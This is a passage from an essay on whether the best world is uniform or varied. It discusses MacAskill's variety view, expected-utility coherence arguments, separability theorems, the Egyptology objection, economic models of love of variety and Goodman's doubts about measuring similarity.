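
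Thornley also objects that one life differs from many, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and no one better off. In his blog post, MacAskill replies that a varied life is open to a similar complaint, since the part of you that exists next Tuesday could ask why it didn't get the best moment. We dismiss that complaint because variety makes your life as a whole better.

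But a varied life does benefit the person who lives it. A varied world could benefit someone in the same way only if all its inhabitants formed something like one collective person. MacAskill is willing to consider this, and argues that utilitarians already deny that the boundaries between persons matter morally. But most utilitarians draw a different conclusion from that denial and value each experience independently of all the others. Someone who thinks persons are as separate as they seem can consistently choose both a varied life and a uniform world.

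MacAskill has another reply that doesn't rely on a collective person. Strict Pareto, the principle behind Thornley's objection, rules out giving weight to art, knowledge or the natural environment whenever they benefit no one. Anyone who thinks these have value of their own has already rejected that principle. A strict welfarist, who thinks only welfare matters, will accept this consequence of strict Pareto.

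### First realization and the imaginary observer

The original *David* seems more valuable than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Forethought suggests that experiences and lives may be similar, with the first of each kind having special value and each further copy having less. Welfarists might even attribute the original *David*'s value to the value of the new kind of experience it made possible.

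The comparison with art and exploration has weak points. Michelangelo had to invent the *David*, while a copyist only has to reproduce it, and the first explorers faced dangers that later visitors didn't. The originals therefore differ from the repeats in skill and courage as well as in order. If two identical minds start enjoying the same symphony at the same instant, neither is imitating the other, and it is unclear which would have the special value of being first.

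Another critic of MacAskill objects that rarity isn't part of any individual's experience. The last lizard of its species doesn't know that it is rare. The critic then imagines two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. The critic argues that calling the mixed world better means imagining an observer who can see into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

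The critic admits that this reasoning might also count against valuing total welfare or equality. Nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare, and if one person has welfare 2 and another has 10, nobody in the sealed rooms feels the inequality. The critic answers that a sum at least counts things people feel, and that moving from 2 and 10 to 6 and 6 changes how each person feels. By contrast, swapping a massage for an equally good meal changes no one's level of welfare.

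Many people think it better to create a very happy person than a different, barely happy one, although neither choice makes an existing person better off. They must therefore reject the demand that every improvement benefit someone, but they could still accept the critic's weaker demand that every improvement involve a difference in how well someone fares. MacAskill must reject the weaker demand too, and the sealed rooms don't show that he is wrong to do so. Someone who values variety can agree that no one inside would notice it and still prefer the mixed world, even if nobody is watching from outside.

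### Welfare that depends on other people

A reader of MacAskill's blog post argues that the solution may be a better theory of welfare rather than a new way of ranking populations. If relationships are part of what makes a life go well, and a relationship with your own clone is worth less than one with somebody different, copies of a person living among other copies would be worse off than the original. The best world would then contain communities of unlike people. Every difference in value would still be a difference in someone's welfare, so Thornley's objection wouldn't apply.

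An agent could then copy the best community indefinitely, as with the villages in the discussion of additive objectives. The reader accepts this and doesn't find endless copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied universe. For people who share that reaction, the problem was that the copies were lonely, not that they were copies. The proposal doesn't help hedonists, though, because they think a perfect simulation of friendship is as good as friendship if it feels the same.

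### Benefits elsewhere in population ethics

MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems. One is the repugnant conclusion, the claim that any population of excellent lives is worse than some large enough population of lives barely worth living. If the total value of near-copies approaches a ceiling as their number grows, and barely good lives cover only a small range of kinds, no number of them can match a rich and varied population. A ceiling on total value also prevents a tiny chance of an enormous gain from outweighing every certain good.

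However, the number of distinct but dull experiences may be astronomical. To keep their total value from exceeding that of the excellent ones, Forethought has to assume that barely good lives cover only a small part of the range of kinds that matter. MacAskill defends this partly by arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely good. But he also appeals to the repugnance of the conclusion he wants to avoid. To that extent, he built the escape from that conclusion into the view, so it isn't independent evidence that variety matters.

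A ceiling gives even an infinite population a finite value, whereas an ordinary sum may be infinite or undefined. But the same reader points out that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible kind of experience presumably already occurs infinitely often. Every kind would then be at its ceiling, and nothing anyone did could make the world better. Additive objectives also have trouble ranking infinite worlds, but their defenders can still say that a local improvement is good in itself, whatever exists elsewhere.

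## Whether rational coherence requires a uniform outcome

The arguments for Homogeneity appeal to welfare. Another argument appeals to rationality, and it would apply to an agent with any goal at all:

1. Capable agents will be coherent, because incoherent preferences cost them things they want.
2. Coherent agents maximize expected utility.
3. Agents that maximize expected utility favor uniform worlds.

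If all this were true, a capable agent that filled its world with a mixture would be making a mistake by its own standards.

The usual example of incoherence is a circular preference. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, accepts free swaps to onion and then to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if it would accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

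### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility for some choice of utilities. Here X, Y and Z are lotteries, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one result.

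- **Completeness:** the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that ranks X no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, also ranks X no lower than Z.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when the chance of Z is high enough.
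- **Independence:** if X is better than Y, then a chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 3 to a varied world that is half A and half C, 2 to a world of all A, and 1 to a world of all C. If it ranks lotteries by their expected utility, it satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, and it prefers the varied world to the other two. The utilities also determine which risks it will take. An even chance of the varied world or all C has an expected utility of 2, so the agent is indifferent between that gamble and the certainty of all A. Another agent could give the varied world a utility of 1.5, prefer all A, and be just as coherent.

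The axioms therefore don't imply that expected-utility maximizers favor uniform worlds. They constrain how preferences over lotteries fit together, but the agent can still rank whole worlds in any order. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending most of these axioms, an outcome contains everything about the past, present and future that matters to the agent, which may care about any feature of the world. Variety would be one such feature. Yudkowsky likewise points out that avoiding circular preferences doesn't settle whether onion is better than pineapple, since there are at least six consistent ways to rank the three toppings.

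A coherent agent's rate of exchange can depend on what it already has. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice trades fruit, and Arbital argues that she will end up with less fruit than she could have had unless her trades fit some set of relative values, such as two apples to an orange. Her objective would be additive if those values had to stay fixed however much fruit she owned, but coherence doesn't require that. For example, an agent that scores worlds by 10√a + 9√b + 8√c would give up 15 As for its first C if it had 100 As, and 23 Cs for its first A if it had 100 Cs. No single exchange rate fits both trades, yet no series of trades can bring the agent back to what it started with, because every trade it accepts raises its score.

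### What is linear in expected utility

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If the agent faces a probability p of all A and otherwise gets all C, its expected utility is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is at most 2, the utility of all A. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the agent never strictly prefers a lottery between two uniform worlds to the better of them. The independence axiom gives the same result without utility numbers. If all A is better than all C, then all A for certain is better than an even chance of all A or all C.

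The varied world is a third outcome with its own utility, not an average of the two uniform worlds. Its utility could be above both of theirs, between them or below both.

Suppose two planets each have room for one token, and the agent can choose between two ways of using a fair coin. The agent assigns the utilities above to worlds with one A and one C, two As, or two Cs.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Expected linear total |
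|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets match | A and A | C and C | 1.5 | 18 |
| Planets differ | A and C | C and A | 3 | 18 |

Each planet has an even chance of an A or a C under both plans. An additive agent considers only those chances, so it is indifferent between the plans. The agent that values variety prefers the second plan, although it would choose two As for certain over the first plan or any other gamble between uniform worlds.

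Some people seem to prefer a lottery to each of its results. *Why you must maximize expected utility* discusses a parent who has one old car and two children, doesn't mind which child gets it, and would still rather toss a coin. Independence rules this out if the only outcomes are "the older child gets the car" and "the younger child gets the car". The essay solves this by including the toss in the outcome, so that a child receiving the car after a fair toss can be better than the same child receiving it because the parent chose. An agent could likewise care about giving A and C a fair chance. That would be a coherent reason to toss the coin, but it is a preference about how the world came about, and there would still be no Cs if the coin landed heads.

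### Separability is the missing premise

The argument requires separability across places. The agent with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 lacks it, because what it prefers on the first planet depends on what the second holds. It prefers a C on the first planet if the second holds an A (a utility of 3 instead of 2), but an A if the second holds a C (3 instead of 1).

Suppose the agent's preferences are separable and the planets are interchangeable, each with the same fixed resources. Some contents are best for one planet when the rest of the world is held fixed. Because preferences are separable, these contents are best for that planet whatever the others hold, and because the planets are interchangeable, they are also best for every other planet. The agent can therefore put them on one planet after another without making the world worse, and it ends up with a uniform world at least as good as the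 original. This version of the exchange argument requires only a ranking of worlds, not numerical values.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability usually leads to a sum. Suppose a world consists of n places, and the contents of each can vary continuously, as a quantity of matter or a level of welfare can. Debreu's theorem has these conditions:

- The ranking of worlds is complete and transitive.
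- The ranking is continuous, so arbitrarily small changes to a world never reverse a strict preference.
- At least three places make a difference to the ranking.
- The ranking is separable for every group of places, so how two arrangements of the group compare never depends on what the remaining places hold.

There are then continuous functions u₁ to uₙ such that one world is at least as good as another exactly when its sum u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) is at least as large, where xᵢ is what place i contains. These functions are unique except for the choice of a common scale and a zero point for each place. If only two places matter, the theorem needs a further condition.

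Debreu's theorem allows a different function for each place, so an additive agent could want As on one planet and Cs on another. It repeats the same contents everywhere only if the places are also interchangeable. The theorem also doesn't determine the agent's attitude to risk. The agent's utility could be the square root of the sum, which would make it more cautious with gambles but wouldn't change which world it ranks first.

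Debreu's theorem assumes a fixed number of places. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, compare populations of different sizes, using only people's lifetime welfare. They assume Pareto, continuity and anonymity, and that every population has a critical level, which is the welfare at which adding one more person leaves the world exactly as good as before. They also assume a strong form of separability called existence independence, which means that the ranking of two worlds doesn't depend on the existence or welfare of people who are equally well off in both.

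The only rankings that satisfy all these conditions give a world the value

Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)],

where uᵢ is a person's welfare, α is a fixed critical level and g is a continuous, increasing function. Total utilitarianism is the case in which g(u) = u and α = 0. A concave g gives priority to people who are worse off. The critical level has to be the same for every population because adding someone at α leaves one population's value unchanged, and existence independence means that the comparison would come out the same if different people, or a different number of them, were in the background.

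Before introducing independence, Blackorby and colleagues had already excluded variety by assuming Pareto and anonymity, which together favor Homogeneity. So their theorem doesn't prove that anyone who values variety must give up separability, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The argument about the planets shows the conflict between valuing variety and separability more clearly, because it doesn't assume that welfare is all that matters.

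Giving up separability also isn't enough to favor variety. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, isn't separable, but it still prefers Homogeneity to Variety.

### Ancient Egypt and distant aliens

Jeff McMahan objected in 1981 that average utilitarianism makes local choices depend on remote facts, and Derek Parfit gave the standard example in 1984. If adding a child is good only when it raises average welfare, then whether to have one depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection.

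Blackorby and colleagues work through a case with the mathematician Euclid in place of the Egyptians. A parent with a disabled child can either spend resources on the child, raising the child's welfare from 0 to 5, or have a second child, whose welfare will be 6. The parent's welfare is 6 either way. If Euclid's welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so average utilitarians favor helping the first child. If Euclid's welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so average utilitarians favor having the second. Total utilitarians favor having the second child whatever Euclid's welfare was, which many people also find wrong. With a critical level of 2, helping the first child is better by 7 to 6, whatever Euclid's welfare was.

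One proposed repair is to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the same problem then arises within a generation. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the Egyptians living at the same time across an ocean nobody could cross. People today would have to consider aliens too far away to contact within a human lifetime.

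Tarsney and colleagues don't think every violation of separability is this strange. Someone who cares about inequality within a political community may reasonably ask how well off a child would be compared with its neighbors. The Egyptians seem irrelevant because they have no morally significant relationship to the child.

People who value variety can answer that similarity is such a relationship. Forethought imagines that trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed, and finds it natural that this would be a reason to create something new instead. On its view, only sufficiently similar experiences affect one another's value, so most remote lives would make no difference. This is a good answer when we know about the replicas, but a weaker one when they may be in galaxies we will never observe, because the agent would have to act on a guess. Anyone who could give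 the agent false reports about those galaxies could change what it builds, whereas an additive agent would ignore such reports.

### Large background populations

If enough people exist whom our choices can't affect, many non-additive views have the same practical implications as additive ones. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove this for several families of views about welfare in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Average utilitarianism, for example, converges with the version of critical-level utilitarianism that sets the critical level at the average welfare of the unaffected people.

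In one of their examples, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarians choose to raise everyone to 2, because no number of new people could bring the average above 1.5. The choice can change if there is also an enormous background population whose average welfare is 1. Raising the original 10 billion people to 2 adds 10 billion to total welfare, and each new person exceeds the background average by 0.5. Average utilitarians therefore prefer to create the new people if there are more than about 20 billion of them, provided the background population is much larger still.

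Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population, since it can include past people, animals and aliens. Their results concern welfare rather than variety, but an objective that takes the square root of each kind's count behaves similarly. Suppose distant galaxies already contain a million tokens each of A, B and C, and the agent scores the whole universe by 10√a + 9√b + 8√c. One more A adds about 0.005, one more B 0.0045 and one more C 0.004. These gains hardly change as the agent uses its 100 units, so it makes 100 As, just as a linear agent would, although the universe as a whole remains varied.

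If the distant galaxies instead contain only a million As, the same agent makes about 56 Bs, 44 Cs and no As. An agent that values variety across the whole universe may therefore have to know what exists elsewhere before it has any reason to produce variety. Whether it converges on one kind also depends on its resources. If it could make 100 million tokens and the background held a million of each kind, it would again make a mixture.

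### Whether trained agents will have additive goals

Coherent agents can value variety, but the agents people build might not. Bales examines how far the coherence argument applies to future AI systems with roughly human abilities or better, and finds weaknesses even in the premises used to derive expected utility. Philosophers have constructed exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome, but this isn't a guaranteed loss.

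It is also unclear whether capable systems will stop being exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets. To profit from circular preferences, someone has to know about them and be able to offer the right trades, and a fraudster will often find it easier to lie. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort and computing power that could improve the system in other ways. Bales concludes that the pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, but perhaps not very close to it.

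However strong that pressure is, it gives an agent no reason to stop valuing variety. An agent with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 has no cycle in its preferences for anyone to exploit. Replacing its objective with an additive one would give it no added protection and would lead to a world it considers worse.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it may prefer a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function, since we can always invent one that rewards whatever the agent does. Shah's argument therefore shows that we can't predict uniform worlds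 from coherence alone. To make any prediction, we need independent evidence about what the agent values.

Simplicity might favor a uniform outcome. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems may have fairly simple utility functions, either because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favor simplicity. One of Bales's examples is a function that assigns 1 unit of utility to every chess game won, wherever and whenever it is played. That function is additive, so an agent maximizing it would repeat whichever game it could win with the fewest resources. An additive agent needs only a rule for scoring one token to score a world, while an agent that values variety also needs a way to sort tokens into kinds and an estimate of how many of each exist.

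Simplicity gives additive goals an advantage, but its size depends on what the agent has already learned. A system that can recognize near-duplicates for other purposes has little more to learn in order to value them less. Training could also reward variety directly, in which case an additive goal would perform worse and training would disfavor it despite its simplicity.

The advantage matters most when an additive agent and one that values variety behave almost identically in training. This would happen if copies lost value only after there were trillions of them, because neither agent makes more than a few in training. A bias towards simplicity would then favor the additive goal, and the agents' behavior would differ only once they had enough resources to make trillions of copies. An agent might also learn an approximation that is easier to compute, such as valuing variety only among the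 things it can observe at one time. It would then make each region varied but build the same region again and again.

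## Diminishing returns and the taste for variety in economics

An agent can value variety by valuing each additional thing of the same kind less than the one before. Economists have long described shoppers this way and have tried to measure how much people gain from having more to choose from.

### The equal-marginal-value rule

Under a linear objective, moving a unit of resource from C to A always raises the total. Under a concave objective, each such move lowers the marginal value of A and raises that of C, so the gain from moving another unit shrinks to zero. At the best allocation, the last unit of resource used on each kind the agent makes adds the same value, and the first unit used on any kind it leaves out would add no more.

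In the three-kinds example, suppose the agent maximizes 10√a + 9√b + 8√c. If a kind has coefficient v and the agent has made x tokens of it, its marginal value is v/(2√x). Setting the three marginal values equal makes each quantity proportional to v², which gives a ratio of 100 to 81 to 64. The agent therefore makes about 41 As, 33 Bs and 26 Cs, and the last token of each kind adds about 0.78. This mix scores about 157, while 100 As score 100.

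With 10 ln a + 9 ln b + 8 ln c, the marginal value of a kind with coefficient v and quantity x is v/x, so the agent makes each kind in proportion to its coefficient, about 37 As, 33 Bs and 30 Cs. A world with no Cs scores minus infinity, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x) makes that score finite and gives the same allocation to the nearest unit, but the agent would then leave out any further kind with a coefficient below about 0.26. The square root has no such cutoff because its slope is infinite at zero, so the agent makes a little of every kind on the list, however small its coefficient.

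Both allocations belong to a family in which quantities are proportional to v^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. σ measures how readily the agent switches between kinds. If C becomes 1% more expensive relative to A, the ratio of Cs to As falls by about σ%.

| σ | A | B | C | Linear total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 37.0 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 907 |
| 2 (square root) | 40.8 | 33.1 | 26.1 | 915 |
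| 5 | 52.1 | 30.8 | 17.1 | 935 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 7.4 | 961 |
| infinite (linear) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Bacteria show the same range of behavior. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* (2026) places two rules for dividing effort among sugars at opposite ends of this scale. The cell specializes in the single best sugar at the linear end and divides its effort in proportion to each sugar's value as σ approaches 1.

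### Convex indifference curves

An indifference curve joins all the combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally. Economists usually draw these curves as convex, meaning bowed towards the origin. With such a curve, the consumer prefers a weighted average of any two combinations on it to either one alone. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, treat this shape as already representing a taste for variety. For example, a consumer who is indifferent between one unit of one good and one unit of another prefers half a unit of each.

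The square-root objective produces curves of this shape. About 156 Cs score the same as 100 As. A world halfway between these two, with 50 As and 78 Cs, scores 141.

How well convex preferences describe people depends on the goods. Lancaster (1990) points out in *The Economics of Product Variety* that economists devised convex preferences for choices between broad groups, such as food and clothing. Applied literally to similar products, these preferences imply that at some prices a shopper would buy every brand on the shelf.

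### The Dixit–Stiglitz utility function

Dixit and Stiglitz wanted to study a trade-off between quantity and diversity. Each new product has a setup cost, so making fewer products saves resources but leaves people with less variety. In the simplest version of their model, the utility a consumer gets from n equally good products is

V = (x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where xᵢ is the quantity of product i and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution between any two products is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the same for every pair and at every quantity. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function.

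To find the value of variety, suppose the consumer spends a total of E evenly on n products that all have price p.

1. The consumer buys E/(np) of each product.
2. The sum has n equal terms, so V = [n × (E/(np))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = n^(1/ρ) × E/(np).
3. Collecting the powers of n gives V = n^(1/ρ − 1) × E/p. Since 1/ρ − 1 equals 1/(σ − 1), utility grows as n^(1/(σ − 1)).

Doubling the number of products multiplies utility by 2^(1/4), an increase of about 19%, if σ is 5, and doubles it if σ is 2. Because utility V is also proportional to spending E, the consumer gains as much as they would from spending about 19% or 100% more on the original products.

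The gain from doubling the number of products is the same whether the consumer starts with one or a million. Lancaster calls this an insatiable taste for variety. Only setup costs limit the number of products worth making. If an agent has 100 units and starting each product takes 5 of them, it should make 4 products when σ is 5 and 10 when σ is 2.

Earlier economists, following Edward Chamberlin, thought that competition among makers of similar products leads to too many products. In the constant-elasticity model, Dixit and Stiglitz found that the market produces fewer than the ideal number. Lancaster traces the disagreement to their assumptions about variety. Chamberlin's analysis gave variety no value of its own, while Dixit and Stiglitz assumed that everyone gains from it without limit. Lancaster thinks the truth lies between these assumptions.

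The formula also uses σ to measure both how easily people switch between existing products and how much they gain from an additional one. *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025) uses a version with a separate parameter q for love of variety, in which an even split over n products is worth n^q × E/p. Dixit and Stiglitz's function is the special case where q = 1/(σ − 1). If q is zero, the consumer still wants an even mixture of the products in the basket but gains nothing from adding another.

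The original formula may give variety too much weight. In *Essays on product variety gains from international trade*, Ardelean estimates that love of variety is 42% lower than Paul Krugman's trade model assumes. If that reduction applies to the exponent, doubling the number of products when σ is 5 is worth about 11% instead of 19%.

### Variety for people who each want one thing

The consumer in Dixit and Stiglitz's model buys some of every product. This is a representative consumer, an imaginary person whose choices, scaled up, match those of the whole market. Dixit and Stiglitz acknowledge that the diversity in their model could come from each person buying many products or from different people buying different ones.

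Another tradition assumes that people differ. In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, customers live along a main street and buy from whichever shop is cheapest once travel costs are included. Lancaster replaced the street with a range of product designs, such as cars with different proportions of speed and size. Each person has an ideal design and needs more of any other design to be equally satisfied. People choose one design because many goods can't be blended. For example, a buyer can't get a mid-range car by combining half a Mercedes with half a Hyundai.

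Suppose 50 people have A as their ideal and 50 have C, and two As satisfy someone who wants C as much as one C does. Making 50 of each satisfies everyone with 100 units, while making only As would take 150. Variety is useful here even though nobody wants a mixture. If all 100 people had A as their ideal, making 100 As would be best.

Shopping data partly fit this second picture. Neiman and Vavra (2023), in *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, found that over about 15 years American households concentrated their spending on fewer products while becoming less alike in which products they bought. They attribute both trends to the growing number of products, which lets people find closer matches to their tastes, and estimate the gain at about half a percent a year in the categories they studied. Brynjolfsson, Chen and Gao (2022), in *Gains from Product Variety*, found that the number of book titles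 on China's largest digital platform nearly doubled, and that most of the new ones sold to customers with unusual tastes.

*The Saturation of Household Spending Diversity* (Kiedaisch, Chai and Rohde, 2023) uses British spending records from 1990 to 2015. As income rises, a household at first spreads its spending more evenly across categories such as food, clothing and travel, and then concentrates it again. But richer households differ in what they concentrate on, so an income group's total spending can keep getting more diverse while each household's spending gets less diverse. Anyone who looked only at the totals could mistake differences between people for each person's taste for variety.

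### A population of identical minds

If every consumer is a copy of one mind with Dixit–Stiglitz preferences, each copy wants some of everything, so the best world contains the same varied life over and over. If each copy instead wants only its ideal product, the best world contains one product and one kind of life. In Lancaster's terms, copying a mind increases a market's depth (the spending power at each point in the range of tastes) but not its width (how much tastes differ).

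Both models take consumers as given, so neither provides a reason to create different minds. An agent that could choose people's tastes might even have a reason to make them uniform. If each product costs 5 units to set up, the agent could save 45 units by creating 100 people who share one ideal product instead of 100 people with ten different ideals, because it would need one setup instead of ten.

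To favor variety across minds, we have to apply the concave function to kinds of life instead of to the goods within a life, with the whole world taking the place of the consumer. But a shopper's taste for mixtures is evidence about what benefits the shopper, and extending it to a whole world faces the same objections as MacAskill's comparison between a varied life and a varied population.

### Measuring the gain from variety

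The Dixit–Stiglitz formula lets economists estimate the value of new products from spending. If all products are equally good and new ones take 10% of spending, the old ones are 90% of the products. Utility has therefore grown by a factor of (1/0.9)^(1/(σ − 1)), a gain of about 2.7% if σ is 5 and 11% if σ is 2. The estimate depends heavily on σ, which economists infer from how purchases respond to prices.

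The classic application is to imports. Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains From Variety*, found that the number of imported product varieties in the United States tripled between 1972 and 2001. They estimated a separate elasticity for each narrow category of goods and calculated that the standard import price index, by ignoring new varieties, had overstated the rise in import prices by about 1.2 percentage points a year. They valued the additional varieties at 2.6% of GDP. Separate elasticities matter because new varieties don't all help equally. *Variety Growth and World Welfare*, by the same economists, observes that more varieties of gasoline add little, while access to French red wine matters more.

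*Globalization, Markups, and US Welfare* (Feenstra and Weinstein, 2017) sets out three objections to the 2.6% figure. Under CES preferences, people buy at least a little of a product however high its price, which can inflate the value of new products. The formula also leaves out crowding, in which each new product adds less as the range fills up. Finally, foreign products can drive domestic ones off the market, reducing variety.

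They estimated a total gain of 0.85% for 1992–2005, using a different demand function that allows for all three. Half of the gain came from variety, and the rest came from competition that reduced firms' profit margins. The total is similar to the CES estimate, but variety accounts for much less of it.

The choice of function can matter even more for a single product. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2019) used store data on frozen juice to compare a CES function with a quadratic one. The estimated gains from new juices were about five times as large with the CES function.

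Estimates of the value of variety can also be too low. Kiedaisch and colleagues show that treating different households as one average household can greatly understate this value when spending patterns change with income. There is good evidence that shoppers gain from variety, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The estimates also count only benefits to buyers, so we can't use them to judge whether a varied world is better when nobody in it gains from the variety.

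### Fixed lists and equal differences

A sum with a separate term for each kind does not account for similarity between kinds. The square-root agent therefore makes 33 Bs and only 26 Cs, even though B is nearly a copy of A.

The square-root objective also requires a list of kinds before the agent starts. If the list treats A and B as a single kind, the agent makes 61 As and 39 Cs. If it instead counts ten colors of A as separate kinds, the agent makes 87 As of various colors, 7 Bs and 6 Cs. The best score more than doubles, from 157 to 338, although the agent can't make anything new. The rule for deciding what counts as a separate kind is therefore a substantial part of the objective.

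Dixit and Stiglitz acknowledge that treating all products symmetrically is restrictive, since physically close products are usually better substitutes for each other than distant ones. The assumption can fail badly in practice. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) explains that under CES demand, a rise in one product's price changes demand for every other product by the same percentage, however similar the products are. The paper therefore analyzes a merger between the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway with a nested CES function, which sorts products into groups and lets people switch more easily within a group than between groups.

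We can do the same with the three kinds by putting A and B in one group and C in another. Suppose the elasticity is 10 between A and B and still 2 between the groups. The objective becomes

√{[(100a)^0.9 + (81b)^0.9]^(1/0.9)} + 8√c,

which reduces to 10√a + 8√c when there are no Bs. The agent now makes about 53 As, 8 Bs and 39 Cs. This is much closer to what someone who values real differences would want, but only because we sorted the kinds correctly beforehand. A fourth kind that resembled both A and C, while A and C remained unlike each other, wouldn't fit neatly into either group.

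## What counts as a different kind, and the Saturation View

If value is the sum of the square roots of each kind's count, 100 identical tokens score 10. Giving each token a serial number and treating every number as a separate kind raises the score to 100. In general, n tokens divided equally among k kinds score k√(n/k) = √(nk), so anyone can raise the score by adding labels that count as separate kinds.

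The square root favors variety only when the kinds are neither too narrow nor too broad. If every token is its own kind, each adds its full value, and the agent in the three-kinds example makes 100 As, as it would under the linear objective. If everything belongs to a single kind, the score is the square root of total value, and making 100 As is again the best choice. The square root doesn't determine how to define the kinds.

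Yudkowsky's example of boredom was a video game that stays the same to us when its pixels change shade. He also imagines aliens with a narrower idea of sameness, for whom a new shade makes a new game. They could play one level forever without getting bored, while we would see their civilization as almost pure repetition. Aliens with a broader idea of sameness than ours might watch one day of one human life and feel no need to look at the rest of us. Everyone in these examples dislikes repetition, and they disagree only about which differences matter.

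### Ducklings, swans and dice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that there is no fact about how alike things really are, which would mean that measuring likeness can't settle the disagreement. His *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) considers the proposal that two things are more alike the more properties they share, where belonging to any class of things counts as a property. If the world contains only A, B and C, then A and B share two classes, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and A and C also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so by this count all pairs are equally alike.

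Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result about descriptions, and Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* illustrates it with a die. The most specific descriptions of a roll are "lands one" through "lands six". Every other description joins some of these with "or". For example, "lands even" means "lands two or lands four or lands six". A description fits both a roll of one and a roll of two if it includes both numbers. It may include or omit each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 descriptions fit both rolls. Another 16 fit only the roll of one, and 16 fit only the roll of two. The two rolls therefore share a third of the descriptions that fit either of them, and so do any two different rolls.

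Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe 1986) groups it with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In both cases, which things count as similar depends on which descriptions we take seriously.

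The natural response is to exclude contrived descriptions such as "lands one or six". Blumson finds that several principled ways of doing this fail. Any two different things still share a third of the descriptions if we count only those that something actually satisfies, and none if we count only the most specific ones. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties formed with "and" but not with "or" or "not", and this restriction leaves each thing with a single property.

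Blumson prefers to keep all the descriptions and give them different weights. Suppose only "odd", "even", "three or less" and "four or more" have any weight. Rolls of one and three share everything that counts, rolls of one and two share a third of it, and rolls of one and six share nothing. This gives sensible degrees of similarity, but logic doesn't determine the weights. Some philosophers think the weights reflect how natural a property is, while Goodman thought they reflect what matters to us at the time.

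Goodman illustrates the point with luggage at an airport. A bystander may group the bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. In another example, two glasses hold colorless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The first two seem most alike, but a thirsty person would group the first and third together after learning that both hold water, the third with a drop of dye, and that the second holds hydrochloric acid.

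Psychologists can ask people to compare colors or sounds and build a map of similarity from their answers. Goodman accepts such maps as measures of similarity under laboratory conditions, but denies that they give a constant measure of overall similarity between objects, because the weight we give each quality changes from one occasion to the next. People's comparisons also don't always behave like distances, which are the same in both directions. In experiments, people typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

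People can still value variety, but an objective that rewards it must include a judgment about which differences are worth having. Counting properties can't replace that judgment.

### Exact copies

Even exact copies, which don't differ in any quality we could weigh, are hard to count, because philosophers disagree about whether copying a mind creates a second experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains in identical conscious states. According to Duplication, there are two streams of experience that feel exactly the same, while according to Unification, there is only one experience, which both brains produce.

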